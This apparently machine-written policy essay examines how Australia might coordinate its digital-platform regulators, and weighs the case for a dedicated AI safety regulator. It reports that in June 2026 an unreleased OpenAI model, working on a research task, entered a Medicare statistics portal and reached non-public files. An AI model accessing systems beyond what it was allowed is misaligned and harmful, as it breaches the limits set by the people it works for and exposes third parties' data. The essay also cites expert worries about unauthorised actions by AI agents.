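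Kate Pounder, then chief executive of the Tech Council of Australia, suggested an Australian body similar to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and guidelines. It would concentrate scarce expertise in one place and publish guidance quickly. This would help all the regulators understand new technology, but it would not tell them which regulator should act.

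### The Senate committee's coordination body

The Senate committee received 77 submissions and tabled its report on 30 November 2023, according to Australian Competition Law's *Influence of international digital platforms*. The committee called the existing framework fragmented, and the first of its eight recommendations was to create a digital platforms coordination body. The body would coordinate the four DP-REG agencies' "collaboration efforts, common responsibilities and tasks" without interfering in their day-to-day functions.

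The committee's one-sentence recommendation does not specify who would sit on the body, who would fund it or whether it would have a statutory basis. The committee wanted the body to make clear to consumers and platforms where to turn when something went wrong. It also wanted the body to develop a regulatory framework requiring platforms to identify the risks of their algorithms and explain how they would address them. Developing such a framework goes well beyond coordination, and the body would need either legal powers or a minister willing to turn the framework into law.

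The committee mostly proposed laws to fill the legal gaps. It asked for compulsory dispute resolution by large platforms, a tribunal for small disputes, a right to delete personal data, mandatory codes on children's data and a ban on anti-competitive bundling of payment services. Keeping these separate from the new body was sensible, because the body was meant to deal with fragmentation and most of the other recommendations would have changed what platforms must do even without it.

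The two government senators on the committee, Jess Walsh and Jana Stewart, questioned the need for another body. In comments that the Parliament of Australia published with the report, they argued that it was unclear what the body would add, since the four regulators already met regularly and shared their knowledge and priorities. They also questioned how it could work legally when separate statutes had set the regulators up as independent agencies with different responsibilities. If the government went ahead, they wanted representatives of consumers, workers and industry to take part.

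The objection about duplication is strong, because the committee described little coordinating work that DP-REG could not do with a budget. The objection about independence is weaker, because Parliament wrote those statutes and can amend them, and a body that takes over no functions does little to threaten the regulators' independence. The objections also apply to different bodies, since a weak one would duplicate DP-REG, while one strong enough to add something would have to limit the regulators' freedom in some way. A workable proposal would need to specify those limits in detail, which the committee did not do. For example, it could require two agencies to publish a joint position within 60 days of a complaint about conflicting demands, but let them decide the content.

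Within days, iTnews' *Gov to stick to current plan on regulating 'big tech'* reported that the government was unlikely to implement the recommendations. A formal response was due within three months, under a practice dating from a 1973 Senate resolution, according to Parliament of Australia's *Government responses outstanding to committee reports*. More than two years later, in about March 2026, the report was among 198 out of 308 that still had no response, according to Peck (2026) in *Silence of the Lambs*.

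The independent parliamentarians Pocock and Chaney, in *Committee reports pile up*, counted about 130 overdue reports under the Albanese government alone, so this silence should not be read as a considered rejection. Walsh and Stewart's comments are a better guide to the government side's views, though they are not a government response.

Some groups wanted Parliament to provide oversight. The Human Rights Law Centre proposed a dedicated committee on digital matters, and several research organisations jointly proposed a Joint Standing Committee on Digital Affairs, arguing that existing committees were overworked and had no time to examine new technology before problems arose. Such a committee could ask DP-REG's members every year which disputes they had failed to settle and which harms they had no power to address. It would be cheap and would not affect the regulators' independence, but it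 could not make the government reply, as the Senate committee found.

### A Digital Affairs Ministry

The Joint Select Committee on Social Media and Australian Society went further in its October 2024 interim report, which called for a Digital Affairs Ministry with "overarching responsibility for the coordination of regulation" of digital platforms, according to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*. The ministry could also coordinate research into how platforms affect Australian society and whether regulation works.

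The proposal is ambiguous about whether the ministry would coordinate or regulate. It starts with coordination, but then includes a remit broad enough for the ministry to "regulate" privacy, consumer protection, competition, online safety and scams. If the ministry only coordinated, it would resemble the upper layers of the ANU model with a single minister in charge, but if it regulated, it would take over work that Parliament gave to independent agencies.

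A ministry that acted as a coordinator would deal with legal gaps better than the other proposals, because responsibility for the relevant laws is spread across several portfolios, including the Treasury, the attorney-general's and communications. A minister whose main job was digital policy would have had a stronger reason to push through the ban on unfair trading, and voters would have known whom to blame for the delay.

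The ministry would be much more worrying as a regulator. A minister who could decide which platforms to investigate would have that power during election campaigns, when those platforms carry political advertising and criticism of the government. Independent regulators may be slow and may disagree with one another, but a platform can't win their favour by treating the governing party well.

The committee also considered funding, which most of the other proposals neglect. It asked the government to explore a levy on digital platforms. The levy would mainly support journalism, but some of the revenue could pay for an independent body to oversee platforms' systems and accredit researchers to use their data. That body might be more useful than the ministry, since regulators and academics both struggle to see what happens inside a platform.

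Paul Fletcher, a former communications minister then in opposition, mocked the idea. Fletcher (2024), in *Labor's weak, vacillating approach to digital policy setting on full display*, pointed out that Labor had abolished the Digital Economy portfolio soon after taking office in 2022. He was mostly accusing Labor of inconsistency, but the abolition also shows a practical weakness in the idea. A prime minister can create a portfolio without legislation and the next can abolish it the same way, so a ministry could be less permanent than DP-REG.

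Industry's evidence to the Senate inquiry a year earlier suggests that it would object to a broad ministry. The Tech Council wanted a more cohesive approach to regulation but warned against "overly broad or piecemeal approaches", which it called a key barrier to innovation. auDA liked the ANU model because it changed no mandates. A ministry that could regulate five areas of law would satisfy neither. Companies could fairly complain that a transfer of powers would leave them unsure for some time which guidance still applied. But they also benefit from having no single official responsible for them, so their preference for light coordination should carry limited weight.

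The government does not appear to have formally responded to this recommendation either.

### A single new regulator

The largest change would be a new regulator for digital platforms. Several submitters to the Senate inquiry wanted something like it. The Human Rights Law Centre asked for an "independent, well-resourced and integrated regulator" with broad powers to gather information and enforce the law. The Law Institute of Victoria would have accepted either a new authority for Big Tech or a collaborative team drawn from existing agencies, as long as it had enough money. Ben Blackburn Racing, a small business, wanted a new agency to make oversight of Big Tech more independent.

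Rupert Taylor-Price, chief executive of the cloud company Vault Cloud, argued for a stronger regulator by comparing digital platforms with airlines and banks. He noted that airline passengers can rely on the Civil Aviation Safety Authority and bank customers on the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, and asked whom citizens can go to when a platform's algorithm treats them badly.

The banking example is imperfect because APRA oversees the soundness of banks and does not resolve customers' complaints. ASIC handles misconduct, and complaints go to a single well-known ombuds service, the Australian Financial Complaints Authority. If the aim is to give citizens somewhere to complain, the ombuds scheme that the ACCC has recommended since 2019 would do so with far less upheaval.

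A single regulator would do more than any proposal based on coordination to settle disputes between agencies and help staff share evidence. It would help most with disputes. If eSafety and the OAIC were divisions of one body, its head could decide whether a chatbot company should scan children's conversations, and the company would get one answer. Staff could also share evidence with fewer of the legal obstacles that now limit sharing between the ACCC and eSafety.

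But the disagreement would still exist inside the merged body, where it would be harder for the public to see. When the Information Commissioner openly objects to something eSafety wants, Parliament learns of the trade-off, whereas an internal memo from the privacy division might never become public. Independence gives each agency a reason to keep arguing for the interest it protects, which is the best version of Hampton's argument about lenses.

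The new regulator's scope would also be hard to define. The ACCC's consumer law applies to supermarkets as well as app stores, and the OAIC's privacy law applies to banks and private hospitals. If the new regulator took only the platform cases, someone would have to decide whether a bank's chatbot or a supermarket's online marketplace counted as a platform, and the same privacy law might come to be interpreted differently for platforms and other businesses. If it absorbed the agencies whole, it would be a very large organisation with many responsibilities besides digital platforms.

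Merging the four regulators would not by itself close any gaps in the law. Unless Parliament also changed consumer law, the merged regulator would have to give the same answer about unused subscriptions that the four gave in 2023.

### The Digital Duty of Care Act

The government has so far preferred to impose new duties on platforms and have an existing regulator oversee them. It introduced the Digital Duty of Care Bill in October 2026, according to Buza and Taha (2026) in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, and Parliament passed it the following month. Smalley reports that online providers must assess and reduce risks, let users opt out of algorithmic feeds, and draw attention to major design changes, such as endless scrolling, that create new harms. Parliament closed these legal gaps without creating a ministry or a merged regulator.

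However, the Act will give the regulators more to coordinate. For example, users will have to prove their age before they can see pornography, which is another point where the aims of eSafety and the OAIC could conflict.

It is not clear that the Act obliges eSafety and the OAIC to cooperate on age checks. The wider disclosure rule in the Australian Government's September draft would allow eSafety to share information but not require it to. Parliament could make a modest addition by requiring eSafety to consult the OAIC before setting expectations about age checks, adapting the duty it placed on APRA and ASIC.

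## The case for and against a dedicated AI regulator in Australia

The new duty of care applies to online services, but hospitals, banks and employers also use AI, and a company can train a dangerous model long before it offers anyone a service. Since 2024 the Australian government has changed its mind twice about whether these gaps call for new law. In November 2026 it announced a dedicated AI safety regulator but has not yet set it up.

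### Two changes of policy

In September 2024 Ed Husic, then the industry minister, proposed mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. The Australian Government (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment and set out three ways to put the guardrails into law. Parliament could amend existing laws one sector at a time, pass a framework law with common duties for existing regulators to enforce, or pass an AI act for the whole economy. Only an AI act came close to implying a new regulator, though Parliament could have given the job to an existing agency. DP-REG's submission on the proposal is its most recent on AI.

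In November 2024, a Senate committee on AI adoption called for dedicated legislation on high-risk uses of AI, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. It wanted the law to cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. Two Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, answered in their *Dissenting report* that AI policy should protect security and intellectual property without getting in the way of opportunities such as new jobs.

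Tim Ayres replaced Husic, the guardrails' sponsor, in May 2025. According to Henry Fraser, a law academic at the Queensland University of Technology, the government then abandoned the guardrails with almost no explanation, although two and a half years of consultation had found existing laws inadequate.

The National AI Plan of December 2025 rested on the opposite view. The Australian Government's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, states that established laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Each regulator handles the harms in its own field and reports any gaps in the law to a new Australian AI Safety Institute (AISI). In February 2026, Fraser writes, the government also scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts after spending 15 months and A$200,000 setting it up. On 1 April the Australian Government (2026) finally answered the Senate committee on AI adoption,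 repeating the plan's approach and offering no AI act.

By July the policy was moving again. In a speech on 15 July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a single national framework of AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. He also promised an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate the work. Five days later, six ministers released the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities*. These were the duty of care, further privacy reform, safety at work, the use of customers' data and AI agents in retail, and automated decisions by federal agencies. Fraser welcomed the energy but pointed out that most of the items had been waiting for months or years.

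The plan for a regulator followed a security breach. On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model working on an internet research task got into a Medicare statistics portal. It reached non-public files but no personal details, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). OpenAI reported the breach three months later in an email to a generic public inbox, according to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026).

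Albanese announced the regulator on 10 November. It would enforce standards on frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. These companies would have to keep their systems secure during development and use, identify and reduce major risks, report cyber incidents quickly, publish their safety frameworks and let independent assessors examine their models. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). One recommendation was that agencies consider criminal law reform, including a possible offence for a company that fails to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its model.

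None of this was law at the start of December 2026. EconoTimes reported on 20 November that the government had not set penalty amounts or a timetable for legislation and planned more consultation before drafting. A parliamentary committee on AI supported both the regulator and a permanent committee to watch over AI in its final report that month, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

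None of these plans assigns DP-REG a role. The National AI Plan's safety chapter and the April response both omit it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026) named the AISI, two cyber security bodies and Services Australia as its partners for the review of the breach, but none of DP-REG's members. DP-REG's terms partly explain this, since they exclude cyber security.

### What the AI Safety Institute can do

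The AISI comes closest to providing the technical staff that DP-REG lacks. It tests frontier models, shares its findings with ministers and regulators, advises them on keeping the law up to date and works with similar institutes abroad. The government said in its April response that the AISI "will not be a regulator". The institute cannot order a company to hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine. If its staff found a model dangerous, they would have to persuade the developer to fix it or find a regulator with the power to act.

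The AISI could still help a great deal with a case like the companion chatbot. Its engineers could test how easily a teenager can get the chatbot to discuss self-harm, and eSafety and the ACCC could both use the results. The two regulators would need their own investigators to find out what the company knew and what it told parents. No formal arrangement connects the AISI to DP-REG, but the forum could start by inviting it to a meeting.

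Money is a bigger problem. The government gave the AISI A$29.8 million over four years, about A$7.5 million a year. That has to cover testing frontier models, advising regulators across the government and taking part in international research, and Fraser considers it far too little. Under the November plan, the AISI would also carry out the independent assessments of companies' models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked in response, "Where are those people in the plan?", and the government has not given much of an answer.

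The AISI also sits inside the industry department, which is responsible for encouraging businesses to adopt AI. This arrangement may never distort a test result, but a company that receives a bad assessment could lobby the department's minister. A statutory body would have more protection from that pressure.

### The arguments for a regulator, with the replies

People who want stronger oversight of AI do not all want a new agency. In 2021 the Australian Human Rights Commission proposed an AI Safety Commissioner, an independent statutory office that would build up other regulators' technical skills, monitor the use of AI and give guidance. Despite its title, this office was closer to an independent AISI than to an agency that fines companies. The 2024 Senate committee wanted an AI act. Fraser wants to give the AISI more money, more independence and stronger powers to hold developers and users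 of AI accountable, which would bring it much closer to being a regulator.

AI causes harm well beyond digital platforms. Software that no DP-REG member would normally examine may misdiagnose a patient, and a job applicant may never learn that an algorithm rejected the application. The rules are also scattered: *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) counted at least 21 mandatory or near-mandatory state and federal policies on government use of AI alone. It found almost no test cases in important areas such as negligence and discrimination.

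The government replies that harms depend on context and that existing regulators know their sectors best. A medical regulator understands how a wrong diagnosis injures someone, while a general AI regulator would have to learn medicine, banking and recruitment. Cramer similarly argues that AI is a set of components for existing regulators to handle. A health department review, *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), partly supports the government's position. It found that the department's own legislation would probably need only minor and technical changes, but added that economy-wide safeguards such as the guardrails might help where gaps exist.

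The reply is convincing for most uses of AI. A hospital needs a regulator that understands hospitals. Many industries use AI, which is a reason to give technical help to regulators beyond DP-REG's four members, but a weak reason to move their cases to a new agency.

**Developers should have duties before anyone is hurt.** Most existing law relies on deciding who was responsible for a harm. Bello y Villarino and Fraser argue that this is very hard with AI because the systems are complex, partly autonomous and difficult to explain. A small business that builds a product on someone else's model may not know what the model can do.

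In August 2025 the campaign group Australians for AI Safety published an expert assessment of five threats from AI, described in *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Of the experts, 86% rated current government measures inadequate against the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, and 80% rated them inadequate against unauthorised actions by AI agents. Experts who take part in a campaign group's exercise may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, ten months later an OpenAI agent took an unauthorised action against a government website, and the government concluded that it needed new rules.

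The government can fairly reply that it has begun to impose duties in advance through the Digital Duty of Care Act, but that Act covers online services and the harm they do to their users, so much of the argument still stands. The argument mainly supports a new law rather than a new regulator, since Parliament could impose duties on developers and have an existing agency enforce them. That agency would then have to hire people who understand frontier models.

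**Expertise is scarce.** Very few people can test a frontier model properly, and regulators that try to hire them will compete with AI companies and each other. Putting these people in one place makes sense, but the AISI already does that without taking cases away from other regulators. A separate regulator could make the shortage worse by recruiting from the same small group. The November plan reduces this risk by leaving the assessments to the AISI, but the regulator would still need enough technical staff to understand the results and defend them in court.

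**One argument for a dedicated regulator is accountability.** Fraser complained in July that it was unclear how the government's priorities fitted together and who would ensure that they did. The role, resources and powers of the new Office of AI were also unclear. Britain has a better-funded forum than Australia, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that no single body coordinates AI regulation there and that this leaves some people without redress.

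Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, took the other side in July, saying the government would pursue AI safety "through every relevant agency and regulator", as reported in Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026). Chaney, an independent MP, disagreed. A weakness of making every agency responsible is that each can assume another is dealing with the problem.

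But a new regulator would add another boundary between regulators' responsibilities. If an AI company's assistant leaked thousands of users' medical questions, the AI regulator could treat the leak as a security failure, the OAIC as a privacy breach and eSafety perhaps as a duty of care matter. The company might have to report it three times. A single body could plausibly oversee the conduct of a few frontier developers, but it could not oversee every use of AI without taking over much of what other regulators do.

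### Cost, delay and Australia's limited influence

A new agency needs a statute, a budget and staff before it can open a case. If Parliament receives the standards legislation in early 2027, the regulator may not start work until some time after that. Existing regulators could act sooner where they have the powers. But the government is in a weak position to complain about delay, because it consulted on the guardrails in 2024, dropped them, and returned to binding rules two years later.

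Critics also doubt that an Australian regulator can do much about companies in California. Bello y Villarino and Fraser accept that Australia has limited influence over AI. According to So, Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain. Arabia wanted to attract the computing centres that train models, and named copyright licensing as the main barrier.

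According to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), the standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, so the government would have some influence over companies with Australian customers even without more data centres. More data centres would increase that influence, but they would also give the government a reason to be lenient with their owners.

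Industry has been less hostile than the Tech Council's earlier warnings about overly broad rules might suggest. OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of incidents like the Medicare breach, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Kwon was apologising for that breach at the time, and a duty to report incidents burdens a company much less than a power to delay its next model.

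### A dangerous model before its release

Suppose an overseas developer is a week from releasing a general-purpose model. The developer's tests show that the model can help an amateur break into hospital computer systems, but nobody has been harmed.

The ACCC could act if the developer had lied about the model's safety. Consumer law also allows ministers to ban consumer goods that may injure people, but that power is mostly useful against products such as faulty toys, and using it on an AI model would be legally untested. The OAIC could investigate whether the developer had trained the model on Australians' personal information, but that has little to do with the danger. The ACMA would have no obvious power to act.

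eSafety has the best chance, and it is still not a good one. The duty of care has not started, and breaking into a hospital network is a long way from the abuse and self-harm that eSafety usually deals with. If the dangerous capability were producing images of child abuse, eSafety would have a much stronger case under its codes and standards. For the hospital model, DP-REG's members could share everything they knew and still probably have no power to stop it. This is a legal gap.

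The AISI could test the model if the developer let it, and could warn ministers and hospitals. A new agency without a new law could do about the same. The prime minister can set up and staff an office, but the developer could still refuse to give it access.

The November standards would change this considerably if Parliament enacted them. The developer would have to allow an independent assessment and reduce the major risks, and the regulator could penalise it for refusing. It is less clear whether the regulator could stop the release. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), treated the lack of this power as separate from the gaps in access to models, safety evidence before release and incident reporting. None of the Australian standards announced so far plainly includes it. This matters a great deal for an open-weight model, because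 a fine cannot retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded.

In October the Australian parliamentary inquiry suggested placing independent experts inside leading AI companies. It also suggested giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. That condition would not apply to this developer, which trained its model elsewhere, but the proposal for independent experts might.

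A check just before release would not have prevented the Medicare breach either, because that model was still unreleased. The proposed standard on security during development targets this problem. It will be the hardest to enforce, since most development happens overseas.

### Existing regulators with a central expert unit

A middle option would keep the existing regulators, give them legal duties to cooperate and support them with a strong central expert unit. Chaney's *AI Policy Whitepaper* describes such a unit: a well-resourced, independent AISI that supports regulators but is not one itself. The commissioner proposed by the Human Rights Commission would have done similar work. The duties to cooperate could follow the one Parliament placed on APRA and ASIC.

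This would help quite a lot in the chatbot case, because eSafety and the OAIC would have to consult each other and would both work from the same technical report on what scanning could detect. But it would do little about the hospital model, because the laws the regulators would be cooperating to enforce do not cover it.

Parliament therefore needs to put duties on frontier developers whichever regulatory model it chooses. A small new regulator could reasonably administer them, because there are only a few such developers and the risks of general-purpose AI are not confined to one sector. Existing regulators could remain responsible for how hospitals, banks and platforms use AI, with the AISI advising all of them. The November plan is fairly close to this, but the government has not announced any duty for the new regulator to cooperate with existing ones.

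That omission would be easy to fix before the bill is drafted. The law could allow the regulator to pass incident reports to the OAIC and eSafety, and require it to consult them when a case affects their work. Otherwise officials may have to search for exceptions to a secrecy rule, as ACCC officials do now. The regulator could also join DP-REG, though the members would need to change the forum's terms before they could discuss a breach like the one at Medicare.
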